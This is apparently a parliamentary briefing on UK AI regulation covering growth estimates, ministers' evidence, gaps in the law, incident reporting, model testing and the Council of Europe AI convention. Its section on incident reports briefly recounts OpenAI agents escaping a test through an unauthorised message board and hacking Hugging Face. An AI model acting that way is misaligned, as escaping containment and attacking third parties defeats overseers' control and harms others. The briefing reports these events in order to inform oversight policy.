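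Despite its emphasis on opportunity, the committee wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve". People who cite the report as a case against regulation leave this out. The committee thought a catastrophe was unlikely within three years and called concerns about human extinction exaggerated. Those three years are nearly over, and AISI has since sent Burnham its warning about control of AI. Members who still use the 2024 report should keep its advice on competition but reconsider its assessment of the risks.

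### What ministers said in 2026

In February 2026 Lord Alton asked Narayan whether the government was putting innovation ahead of effective regulation. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people too often think of innovation and safety "as involving trade-offs", and that he was more interested in finding the "very significant overlaps". The overlaps exist, but a minister who talks only about them does not have to explain which aim takes priority when the two conflict.

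Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, pointed out that medicines need approval before sale and that AI systems generally do not. Narayan replied that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet", and that most regulators check whether companies have obeyed the law after release. Much of the disagreement depends on this choice of comparison, because the seller of a medicine has to prove that it is safe, while internet companies can launch first and regulators have to find any harm. A committee could ask a minister to defend the comparison for a particular use, such as diagnosing patients.

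She also raised the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which she said had removed most restrictions on automated decisions about people, except where the data is especially sensitive. Narayan denied that it had taken away any rights, because people must still be told about such decisions and can contest them or ask for a human to intervene. This looks like a trade-off, though perhaps a reasonable one, because organisations can automate more decisions but a person who objects has to notice and complain afterwards.

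The government was also planning an AI Growth Lab, a "sandbox" in which companies can test products under supervision while regulators relax some of the rules. Narayan said the government had consulted on red lines, and that human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property had been at the front of his mind. By planning red lines, he accepted that growth must sometimes give way, but he could not yet say where they would be.

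Three ministers appeared before the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July. Byrne asked Narayan to explain how Britain expected AI to produce growth. Narayan said the government would pursue invention in a few areas, such as drug discovery, but that the "bulk of our focus" was on getting businesses to adopt AI. He said the government was not trying to spend a great deal of public money on a frontier language model.

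The claim that safety rules for frontier developers would greatly slow Britain's growth is weaker if most of the gain comes from British businesses using AI. Rules for a few mainly American developers would then matter chiefly if they delayed a model's arrival in Britain or kept it out. Either could happen. Byrne said that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models only weeks earlier, though British regulation was not the cause.

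Justin Madders, a Labour MP, asked whether the rules needed to change to attract investment. Blair McDougall, a business minister, first talked about the difficulty growing companies have in raising money. When Madders pressed him, he agreed that a new approach was needed and described a bill that would let regulators run more sandboxes. One of his examples was self-steering ships, where the obstacle was that Britain has no regulatory framework for them. He said sandboxes could give such firms certainty, which leads to investment.

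The ministers also used the trust argument. McDougall said businesses' use of AI was "often quite widespread but quite shallow", partly because people were unsure how far to go with it. This suggests that distrust limits how much businesses do with AI more than whether they try it. He also mentioned a lack of support and fear of being tied to one supplier. John Cooper, a Conservative, recalled hearing about a well-known company that had asked Newcastle University to "give us AI" without knowing what it wanted. Safety rules would not help that company. None of the ministers estimated how much of the problem was due to distrust.

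McDougall gave one figure, estimating that the economy would gain about £7.5 billion if the government trained 10 million people by 2030 and each became 1 per cent more productive. That is £750 a person, which is plausible, but the 1 per cent is an assumption and nobody asked where it came from.

By September, after the summer's incidents, Narayan was writing to Byrne that "our overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people." If he meant this literally, growth comes second whenever it conflicts with safety or security, and members can hold him to that.

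### The French hearing of April 2026

OPECST, the French Parliament's office for scientific assessment, heard a more exact version of the trust argument at the hearing recorded in its *Où va l'IA* (2026). Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computer science institute, said that if AI is to go beyond social media, advertising and image generation, developers must be able to offer guarantees and measure how uncertain a model's answers are. He said they were very far from doing so. Another witness, Jean Ponce, said that 90 per cent confidence is not enough in robotics, because a robot that gets something wrong may break or hurt someone.

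On this account, trust depends on research as much as on law. Parliament can require companies to disclose how often a model fails, but requiring them to guarantee that it won't fail isn't useful while nobody knows how to do that. Laurent Simon, a computer scientist at Bordeaux, described a possible solution in which a language model writes an algorithm and separate software proves mathematically that the algorithm is correct.

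Gerbeau also worried about large firms, though he did not blame regulation for their power. He gave the example of Prism, an OpenAI tool for writing scientific papers. If many researchers adopt it, he argued, others will feel they have to, and OpenAI will gain access to research that is still being written. He wanted Europe to develop alternatives.

Alexandre Sabatou, who co-wrote the office's 2024 report, asked whether the witnesses' enthusiasm for "frugal" AI, which needs less data and computing power, was an excuse for Europe's failure to match American investment. They all said no. Gerbeau had earlier described an algorithm that could let robots run on ordinary processors at a hundredth of the cost. Simon conceded that the first stage of training a language model can't be frugal. Researchers who work on frugal methods naturally defend them, but notably, nobody in this exchange blamed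 the EU's AI Act for the investment gap.

Raja Chatila, a roboticist who advises the office, had said in his opening remarks that excitement about AI must not make people forget ethical principles or legal duties, especially those under the act. He did not discuss what those duties cost, and a legislator who agrees with him still has to decide how much is acceptable.

### The figures in "Guardrails for growth"

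The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*, with the economic benefits of AI, before describing the dangers and the ten gaps in the law. It cited OECD estimates that AI could raise the growth of UK labour productivity (output per hour worked) by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. The committee said this was equivalent to "up to £38 billion" of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

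The £38 billion and £400 billion figures both use only the top of the range, and the bottom gives much smaller amounts. The committee based them on current output, which they imply is about £2.9 trillion. An extra 1.3 per cent of that is £38 billion. If the extra growth continues for ten years, output ends up 13.8 per cent higher (1.013 to the power of ten is 1.138), which is £400 billion.

| Extra growth a year | Gain in the first year | Gain in the tenth year |
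|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points (bottom of the OECD range) | £12 billion | £120 billion |
| 1.3 points (top of the OECD range) | £38 billion | £400 billion |

The committee's sentence is accurate because it says "up to" £400 billion, but that figure alone doesn't show that the same estimates allow for less than a third of it. The calculation also assumes that people work as many hours as before. If AI puts some of them out of work, productivity could rise by 1.3 per cent a year while output rises by less.

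The OECD economists explain their method in a short summary by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They multiply three things together:

- **The gain on each task:** experiments found improvements of about 14 per cent in customer service and up to 56 per cent in coding, and the economists use an average of 30 per cent.
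- **The share of tasks that AI can speed up:** this is 50 to 80 per cent in fields such as finance and software, but only about 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction.
- **The share of businesses that use AI in their main work:** they expect between 30 and about 60 per cent in the UK by 2034.

Britain does well in these estimates because about 23 per cent of its economy is in the five sectors most exposed to AI, compared with around 15 per cent in Japan, Italy or Germany. The top of the range assumes that businesses adopt AI as quickly as people adopted mobile phones, and that the AI is more capable than the basic language models of 2023. The bottom assumes those basic models and adoption at the much slower pace at which electricity spread. The economists had no comparable survey of British businesses, so they estimated current adoption from the country's digital infrastructure,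 skills and mix of industries.

Other estimates vary widely. Filippucci and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects only about 0.1 points a year. At that rate Britain would gain £3 billion in the first year and £29 billion in the tenth. An earlier paper by three of the same OECD economists, Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Miracle or Myth* (2024), put the top of its range for the United States at 0.9 points a year.

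There is also good reason to think the OECD range is too low. Even its more optimistic scenarios assume 2023 language models with extra software built around them, and the models of late 2026 can do far more. The committee's £400 billion may therefore be about right, or even too low, but a report published in 2026 should have shown the whole range and explained what reaching the top of it would require.

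### How much of the gain depends on regulation

The OECD calculation does not include regulation. The economists recommend better internet access and data centres, more training, healthy competition, and making it easier for workers and capital to move between industries. The committee may be right that AI will spread faster if people trust it, but the £400 billion figure is not evidence for this. It also wouldn't support an opponent of regulation who presented the whole amount as what Britain would lose if Parliament passed a safety law.

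A law could still affect the result by changing how quickly businesses adopt AI or which models they can buy. At current output, each tenth of a percentage point of annual growth is worth about £3 billion in the first year and £30 billion in the tenth. Members can use these figures to test, for example, a claim that a law would make the economy £100 billion smaller after ten years. To do that, the law would have to cut annual growth by about a third of a percentage point. A cut that large would remove most of the gain at the bottom of the OECD range, and a rule requiring a few developers to report accidents is very unlikely to have that effect.

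The calculation also leaves out the cost of things going wrong. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript published by Byrne. A £30 billion disaster, which would meet the Lords committee's definition of catastrophic, would cancel most of the first year's gain even at the top of the range. A law that reduced the yearly chance of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth £300 million a year, before counting any deaths. Nobody can measure that chance well, but leaving it out of the calculation treats it as zero.

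Regulation might also create growth directly through AI assurance, the business of testing and evaluating AI systems. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the Business and Trade Committee (2026) in April that this industry was "going to get very big" and that Britain could lead it. The committee repeated the idea in November but gave no figure. Compulsory testing would certainly bring testers more customers. But when one British company pays another for a test, the country gains only if the test prevents harm or makes the product easier to sell. Exports are a better prospect, though they depend more on other countries' rules than on Britain's.

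The evidence that regulation drives companies away is no stronger. At the April session Joshua Reynolds, a Liberal Democrat, cited a government study in which one in three British AI leaders were considering moving abroad, mostly to the United States. Lawrence replied that members should be careful about who counted as an AI leader, and that people with something to sell, such as infrastructure, dominated the advice the technology department received. Reynolds also mentioned funding and a shortage of skilled people. Members would need to know why the leaders were considering leaving before blaming regulation, particularly as Britain had no AI safety law.

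Careful comparisons between countries could help members. Germany, France and Italy are all subject to the EU's AI Act, yet the OECD economists expect AI adoption in Germany to keep pace with Britain and the United States while France and Italy fall behind. Something other than the act must explain the difference. But the economists used surveys from before most of the act's duties took effect, so its own effect may not have shown up yet.

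The table suggests what would be more convincing.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The rule will deter investment | Companies that moved or cancelled a project, and named a similar rule as the reason |
| The rule will keep new models out | Later release dates in countries with a similar rule than in those without one |
| The rule will increase adoption | Businesses that named distrust as their main obstacle, and used AI more after the rule took effect |
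| The rule will entrench large firms | Compliance costs as a share of revenue, for small and large developers |
| The rule will create an assurance industry | Contracts from foreign customers |

The AI Growth Lab could supply some of this evidence if the government designs it as an experiment. Regulators could relax a rule for some applicants and compare them with similar companies that still have to follow it. They would need to record accidents and complaints as well as sales, or the results would show only what the rule costs.

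### Questions about a claim that a rule will cost or create growth

A committee can put the same questions to a minister, a company or a campaigner, whichever side they are on:

1. Which rule do you mean, and which companies would have to follow it?
2. How much would it add to growth or take away, in pounds or tenths of a percentage point, and over how many years?
3. Would it do this by changing investment, adoption, access to models or exports?
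4. If you are using a published estimate, what is the bottom of its range, and does regulation appear in the calculation at all?
5. Which country or industry already has a similar rule, and what happened there?
6. What would accidents and misuse cost without the rule?
7. Who would pay for the rule, who would profit from it, and are you one of them?
8. Is there any harm you would want to prevent even if the rule did reduce growth?
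9. What result, two years after the rule takes effect, would convince you that you had been wrong?

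## Turning voluntary promises into law

In 2024 the British government accepted that promises from AI companies were not enough. In the King's Speech of 17 July, it said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not commit to a bill that year. It was firmer in its January 2025 reply to the Commons science committee's report on AI governance. According to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), published by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules. They also said they would put AISI on a statutory footing, so that an Act of Parliament would define its job.

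Ministers later drew back from legislating. In February 2026 Narayan thought AISI needed no statutory basis, but by September he had not ruled out any option. That autumn, two committees tried to revive the idea of a law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a broad AI bill in September, and the business committee published a report on frontier AI in November.

### The ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee organised *Guardrails for growth* around ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The table pairs each gap with the closest promise from the AI summits.

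| Gap | Nearest summit promise |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | Ministers planned shared thresholds in Seoul; companies promised to set their own |
| No legal power to get access to models | The Bletchley testing agreement |
| No independent check of safety claims | Companies promised in Seoul to explain how outsiders help assess risks, if they do |
| Too little control over training, containment and companies' internal use of models | Companies promised in Seoul to assess risks during training "as appropriate" |
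| No proof of safety before release | Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks |
| No duty to report incidents | None |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Companies promised in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | The same promise |
| Inadequate liability and redress | None |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | None |

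Three of the gaps have no summit promise behind them, so a law that only made the existing promises binding would leave them open.

The missing definitions affect most of the other gaps, because a tester needs to know what result would be bad enough to stop a release. The business committee thought the government, rather than each company, should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for that decision. Members could start from the Lords committee's 2024 definition of a catastrophe and ask how likely one would have to be before a regulator intervened.

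The committee also described five approaches that might all be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international cooperation leading to a convention. Each has limits on its own. Criminal penalties can punish someone who uses a model to plan an attack, for example, but they do not help when a model escapes during a test and nobody intended harm. The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

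### Reaching a developer abroad

Parliament can set conditions on what AI companies sell in Britain and make their British offices answer for the parent company, even though a British regulator cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco. It could also copy the EU's AI Act, which requires most non-EU companies to appoint a representative in the EU before they put a general-purpose model on the market. This gives officials someone within reach to question.

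Foreign companies don't always cooperate. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and it refused to pay.

A large AI developer has more to lose in Britain than 4chan does, including business customers and government contracts, but it will still compare the cost of obeying with the value of the British market. Filing an incident report costs very little, whereas delaying a model worldwide to satisfy one country could cost so much that the developer might prefer to launch everywhere except Britain. Parliament can therefore expect foreign companies to accept cheap duties fairly readily and to resist expensive ones, even if the penalties are the same.

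### A right to test models

A statutory right to test AI models would replace the Bletchley agreement. The law would need to settle what that agreement left vague, including which models developers must hand over and how early.

Enforcement could be simple, because the regulator could forbid a developer to sell an untested model in Britain. But if the developer then released the model only in other countries, Britain would be little safer. Criminals abroad could still use it to attack British hospitals, and AISI would have lost its chance to find the model's weaknesses first.

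The main argument against compulsion is that it could damage the access AISI already has. If access were a legal duty, a company's lawyers might hand over only what the law demanded and tell the engineers to say nothing more. As Narayan told MPs in July, hardly any other government has such access, so Britain's arrangement is worth protecting.

The business committee wanted both to strengthen this cooperation and to add legal powers. Parliament could reconcile the two aims with a reserve power, which the government would use only when a developer refused to cooperate. Companies that already work well with AISI would notice little change, but a company thinking of withdrawing would know it might have to hand over its model anyway.

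Putting AISI on a statutory footing is a much smaller step. An Act could establish the institute, protect its independence and define its purpose without giving it power to compel anyone. The government's January 2025 plan seems to have been of this kind, since SCL reports that it was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. Without an Act, a later government could close AISI or change its purpose without asking Parliament, as ministers did in 2023 when they turned a taskforce for British AI into a safety institute. Narayan's view that the institute needs no statutory basis is reasonable if the only question is whether it can do its present job.

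### Incident reports and whistleblowers

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to the September letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to Narayan. A right to test models would not have covered this accident, but a duty to report incidents could have, depending on how the law defined an incident.

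Such a duty would go beyond anything companies promised at Bletchley or Seoul. The government already accepts the principle of mandatory reporting for cyber attacks. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which includes the 24-hour reporting rule, toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, according to the Prime Minister's Office. On that description, if an escaped AI agent broke into a British data centre, the data centre would have to report the attack but the agent's developer would not. Members could try to close this gap by amending the bill, if the change fell within its scope. The business committee already planned to compare the bill with the evidence from its October hearing.

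Reporting is among the easiest duties to impose on a foreign company because it takes little work. The EU also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, so a British rule with similar definitions would mostly mean sending the same report to a second regulator. Detecting unreported incidents is harder, because a regulator cannot penalise a company for hiding an accident in California unless someone tells the regulator about it.

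Reporting therefore also needs whistleblower protection. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects British workers who reveal a danger to health or safety, but many of the staff who see worrying test results work in the United States under American contracts, and Parliament cannot stop an American employer from dismissing them. It could at least give AISI or a new regulator a secure channel for receiving their evidence, and forbid companies from punishing staff in Britain for using that channel. MPs would then depend less on testimony from people who have already left their companies.

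### Proof of safety and the power to stop a release

The Seoul commitments let a company judge for itself whether its model is safe enough. A law could require the company to show a regulator why the model is safe enough before releasing it, with independent experts checking the argument. The company would carry the burden of proof, as a drug company does.

Deciding how much proof to demand is difficult. AISI told Burnham in November that nobody has reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. If Parliament asked for such proof, no company could provide it, and the law would in effect ban the most capable models. Requiring only a well-written document would let every model pass. A workable standard would probably name a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and require evidence on each.

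A power to halt deployment would replace the companies' Seoul promise to hold back models whose risks they cannot mitigate. It would also settle what happens when AISI and a developer disagree. For a closed model, the regulator could order the company to stop serving British customers. If the company refused, a court could order British businesses that resell or host the model to stop doing so.

None of this works for an open-weight model, because it can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. The business committee calls this "irreversible release". It notes that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models, and that these are likely to spread because they are cheap and easy to adopt. A British law could require safeguards before publication, but a developer with no business in Britain would have no reason to obey it. Parliament could still regulate the British companies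 that build products on such a model.

Internal use is hard to regulate too, because a company that uses a new model only in its own laboratory has not yet sold it in Britain. Such use may also carry the greatest risk, if companies are using AI to build more capable AI. Parliament could make approval to sell a new product in Britain depend on the developer's conduct abroad. The developer would have to show how it contained the model during training and disclose any escapes. This would give a regulator some influence before the next release, but it could not stop an experiment already under way in another country.

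### Liability and a general duty

No summit promise covers liability, which lets people harmed by an AI system claim compensation from whoever was responsible. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. For instance, a council that buys software to screen benefit claims may be liable for discrimination it could not have detected. Parliament could make the developer share responsibility whatever the contract says.

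Liability has one advantage over fines when the developer is abroad. American courts will often enforce a foreign award of damages, but they generally won't collect a foreign government's fine. A British business that won compensation could therefore pursue the developer's assets in the United States. To win, it would have to prove that the model caused its loss, which may be impossible without the developer's records. Compensation is also poor protection against catastrophes, because the developer might go bankrupt long before it had paid everyone.

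A general duty to prevent harm would be broader. Britain already has a similar duty in workplace safety, under a 1974 Act that requires employers to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable. Because that duty is general, Parliament did not have to list every dangerous machine in advance. A similar duty for AI would turn the Seoul promise to mitigate risks into a legal obligation without requiring Parliament to predict every future system. A regulator or court would decide whether a company had done enough.

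Companies would object that they could not know in advance what the law required. The objection has some force, especially in a field with few settled methods. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance and updating it as models changed, though that would give unelected officials a great deal of influence over what the duty meant. To enforce a general duty well, the regulator would also need access to models and incident reports. Without that access, it would usually find out about a breach only after the harm had occurred.

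### Whether the testers should also regulate

If Parliament created these powers, it would have to decide whether AISI should become a regulator or remain only a tester.

Aviation suggests a reason to keep testing and enforcement separate. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch looks for the causes of crashes and does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can punish them. Pilots have less reason to hide a mistake from an investigator who cannot take away their licence. Engineers at an AI company may likewise speak more freely to testers who cannot fine their employer. Separation would also spare AISI from defending its earlier judgement if a model it had cleared turned out to be dangerous.

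A second body would compete with AISI to hire the very few people who can test frontier models well. The business committee warned that the government cannot manage AI safety unless Britain keeps renewing its skills at the frontier. The Prime Minister's Office says the Budget provided another £500 million, but the sum also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

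A small regulator could avoid much of the duplication by asking AISI to carry out tests and making the legal decisions itself. The law would have to specify what AISI must pass on. If AISI had to report everything, companies would treat its staff as inspectors, and the benefit of separation would disappear. But the regulator would need to be told about serious dangers, because otherwise it would be making decisions without the most important evidence. Parliament could require AISI to report dangers above a stated threshold and let it keep the rest confidential.

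### The human rights committee's wider bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights started from different harms. It had heard about employers whose software flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. Its report of 14 September has 233 paragraphs and 20 formal recommendations, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*.

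The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a law that places heavier duties on riskier systems. A tool for planning parties or shopping would face light rules. A system with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or use it, and everyone in the supply chain would have to check for risks according to their role. Organisations would have to tell people when an AI system might significantly affect them, and explain what they are using it for. The committee adds that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. An official might, for example, approve hundreds of automated decisions a day without reading them.

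The committee suggests banning subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, with a public consultation to settle the list. Rijo also quotes a much broader ban, on developing or providing very powerful systems that risk "widespread and very serious harm", including systems that could escape effective human control. Such a ban would go further than a power to halt a particular release. The ban on providing these systems would matter more in practice than the ban on developing them, because the leading developers train their models abroad. Parliament would also need a test for deciding which models could escape control, and experts do not yet have a reliable one.

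A single independent regulator would oversee all this, with the power to write codes of practice and punish companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that existing regulators can neither test a system before release nor block the release of one that is unacceptably risky, a gap the new regulator would fill.

The two committees' proposals overlap, but a bill combining them would be harder to pass. Many businesses that are not concerned with biological weapons or runaway AI would lobby against rules on hiring software, which could delay the whole bill. A shorter bill on frontier developers would affect far fewer companies, and the Commons science committee asked for a tightly focused bill in 2023. But the shorter bill would not help the worker whom faulty software had marked as a troublemaker. If ministers can find time for only one bill, they could use it to cover frontier safety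 and set up the new regulator, then expand the regulator's powers later.

The government replied on 20 November, six days after the deadline. Business Quarter reports that the government emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. Campaigners seem to have missed the reply, since the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, said that the government had not replied.

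### The case for existing law

Ministers have a serious argument for regulating AI where people use it. The same model can write birthday poems and help a doctor choose a drug, and a health regulator understands the second use far better than a general AI regulator would. This approach also works when the developer is abroad, because the hospital using the model is in Britain. For open-weight models from China, the British user may be the only party that British law can reach.

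Relying on specialist regulators works badly for dangers that do not depend on any particular use. No hospital or bank can find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and no sector regulator is responsible for an accident in a developer's laboratory. The reply therefore answers part of the human rights committee's case by emphasising specialist regulators, but it does not explain who would stop a dangerous model before release.

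The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also gives ministers powers to make AI safety regulations much more quickly than they could pass a bill, though Rough found these powers still unused in October. Members should be cautious about relying on them for anything large, because regulations cannot go beyond what the parent Act allows, and Parliament can normally only accept or reject them, not amend them. A committee could ask ministers which of the ten gaps they believe the Act lets them close. Ministers could start on those at once, but would need a bill for any others.

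### Whether international rules should come first

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter. There is a good case for this order. The most dangerous work happens in countries that Parliament does not control, and an agreement with them would achieve more than any British law. Companies would also find one set of rules easier to follow than twenty. A government that brings a finished law to a negotiation may seem to be asking everyone else to adopt it. Burnham avoided that impression when he told MPs, in the exchange Byrne published, that Britain has no "monopoly on the wisdom here". A law aimed at American companies might also lose him American support before the talks had properly begun.

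The opposite view is that domestic law helps a country negotiate with others. Britain could show other governments a working reporting system, with definitions that companies have already tested. It would also be in a better position to ask those governments to accept duties it had imposed at home.

The history of ozone regulation partly supports this view. In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. American producers then had a reason to want the same limits on their foreign competitors, and by 1986 they supported international controls. The following year, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs worldwide. But Britain is not a major producer of frontier models, whereas the United States was a major producer of CFCs, so a British law would give American developers less reason to demand that China follow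 the same rules.

Britain's tax on large online platforms is a closer comparison, because it also falls mainly on American companies. In April 2020 the government began taking 2 per cent of the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earned from British users, and promised to repeal the tax once an international solution was in place. The United States threatened tariffs. In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on the outline of a deal, but the part meant to replace the British tax had not taken effect four years later. Acting first brought a threat of retaliation, as supporters of Burnham's order would expect, but Britain would have collected nothing from the tax if it had waited for the deal.

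The British government does not wait for other countries before legislating on cyber security. In a June 2026 debate published by Parallel Parliament, a peer said that ministers were legislating on cyber security but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety". Cyber attacks cross borders at least as easily as AI models do, so if Britain can require hospitals and data centres to report incidents without a treaty, it can probably require AI developers to do so too.

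The greatest weakness of Burnham's argument is timing. If a law takes about a year to pass, as Donelan estimated, a bill that waited for the Manchester summit would become law in late 2028 at the earliest. A general election is due by August 2029, so a new regulator would have only a few months to hire staff before the vote. If the summit failed or ran late, the election might come before the 2024 promise was fulfilled. Business Quarter reports that Burnham accepted AI might advance so quickly that governments would have to introduce safeguards before the summit, but he gave no timetable for a bill.

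Both committees treated domestic legislation and international cooperation as compatible. The business committee listed international cooperation among approaches it called "interlocking", and the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted Britain to keep a leading role at AI summits while passing its own bill.

Whether Parliament should legislate before or after an international agreement depends on the rule. It could require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and put AISI on a statutory footing now, because these measures cost companies little and would fit almost any later agreement. It has more reason to wait for other countries before trying to control how developers train and contain their models, because a British rule would have little effect alone. The case for acting now on a power to halt deployment is less clear. Britain would want that power in an emergency whatever the G20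 decided, but it would work much better if other large markets stopped the same model on the same day.

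## What parliaments and national institutes do in international agreements

Britain signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a binding international agreement, in September 2024, more than two years before Burnham set out his plans for the G20. The convention comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Britain had not ratified the convention by late October 2026, and members of both Houses have been trying to find out why.

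### What the convention requires

The convention is strictest about governments themselves. A country that joins must apply it to the AI systems of public authorities and of companies acting for them (Council of Europe, 2024). People must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that relied on such a system, and must have somewhere to complain. The government must also assess risks, require tests before first use "where appropriate", and consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights. An independent body must check that the country complies.

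The convention is less strict about other private companies. Each country must "address risks and impacts" from their AI, but it can either apply the convention's main duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Norway and the EU chose the main duties and Ukraine chose other measures. The page lists no declaration from Britain, which therefore has until ratification to decide.

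The convention would do little about frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A lawyer might argue that the convention therefore applies to the OpenAI agents that hacked another company during a test in July 2026. But nothing in it would require a developer to give a government a model to test.

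Even the firmer duties leave countries a lot of discretion. In its explanatory report on the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) says that no provision is meant to create new human rights and that countries can comply through existing laws or even guidance with no legal force, so a government could ratify the treaty and change very little. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treatment of public authorities and companies to the negotiations, in which governments had to find wording that would suit European countries and eleven other states, including the United States and Japan.

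A binding agreement still differs from a summit declaration in several ways.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under international law | None | Yes, for countries that ratify, once it is in force |
| Approval by the UK Parliament | Not needed | Either House can object before ratification |
| Reports on progress | None required | Within two years of joining, then at intervals |
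| Disputes between countries | No procedure | Negotiation or other peaceful means, but no court of its own |
| Leaving | A government can simply ignore it | Formal notice of at least three months |

Requiring governments to report to other countries on what they have done would probably help legislators most, because each parliament could then check its own government's report.

### Who has signed and who has ratified

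Twenty countries and the EU had signed the convention by 23 October 2026, according to Overheid.nl. Only the EU had ratified it, at a meeting in Moldova on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The convention's duties do not apply to anyone until it enters into force, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

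No EU country has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention separately, probably because the EU's AI Act already covers much of the same ground. MEPs did vote on the convention, consenting to it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

### Asking why Britain had not ratified

Peers raised the convention soon after Britain signed it. In October 2024, Lord Vallance told them there was an obligation "to consider how private sector activities can be taken into account" (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The duty is stronger than he described, because a country must address the risks from private companies and can choose only how to do so. In March 2025, a peer asked how the government planned to put the convention into effect (Parallel Parliament, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2025).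 Lord Clement-Jones asked on 3 February 2026 when Britain would ratify it (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

Three weeks later, at the Joint Committee on Human Rights, the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne asked Narayan whether anything stood in the way of ratification. Swayne added that no other signatory had ratified either, which was true at the time. Narayan said he saw "no significant obstacles", because the convention mostly applies existing human rights to AI, but he said its sweeping scope meant a lot of work. He gave no date for ratification, and the committee did not ask for one.

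Swayne then asked how the government would extend the convention to private companies that were not working for public authorities. Narayan said that, nearly eighteen months after Britain signed, the government was still working out how to fit the convention into a system of separate regulators, and that whether the scope would expand in this way was "still an open question". The answer matters because the Human Rights Act applies only to public authorities, as Baroness Chakrabarti had pointed out earlier. Narayan had replied that equality law covers private employers, which is true but leaves out rights such as privacy and free expression.

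Lord Murray, a Conservative peer, was more precise, asking whether people harmed by AI could already get the redress that the convention requires. Narayan listed the courts, the data protection regulator and the online safety regulator, and admitted that some routes worked much better than others. Murray described the minister's dashboard as "blinking yellow rather than green". Because Murray had asked about a specific duty, members could compare the answer with the treaty.

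The best clue to the delay came from a question on a different subject. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee and attended as a guest, asked whether the government had finished analysing the gaps in AI regulation. Narayan said he had not seen a single study of that kind, though his department had looked for gaps in online safety and closed one. Ministers cannot know which laws to change before ratifying the convention until someone has compared the whole of the law with it. A committee could ask the government for that comparison and for its expected completion date.

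In September the committee recommended that a new AI bill should give the convention full effect, according to Rijo.

### How the UK Parliament approves a treaty

Britain cannot ratify the convention until the government has laid it before Parliament, as Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* explains. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 sets out the steps:

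1. The government lays the treaty before both Houses, with a memorandum explaining it. There is no deadline for this, so a treaty can wait for years after signature.
2. A period of 21 sitting days begins. Only days when both Houses sit count, so it usually lasts five or six weeks, or longer if there is a recess.
3. If neither House votes against ratification in that time, the government can ratify.
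4. If only the Lords object, ministers can still ratify after giving Parliament a written statement of their reasons.
5. If the Commons objects, ministers who still want to ratify must give their reasons, and another 21 sitting days begin. The Commons can object again, and can keep doing so for as long as it likes.

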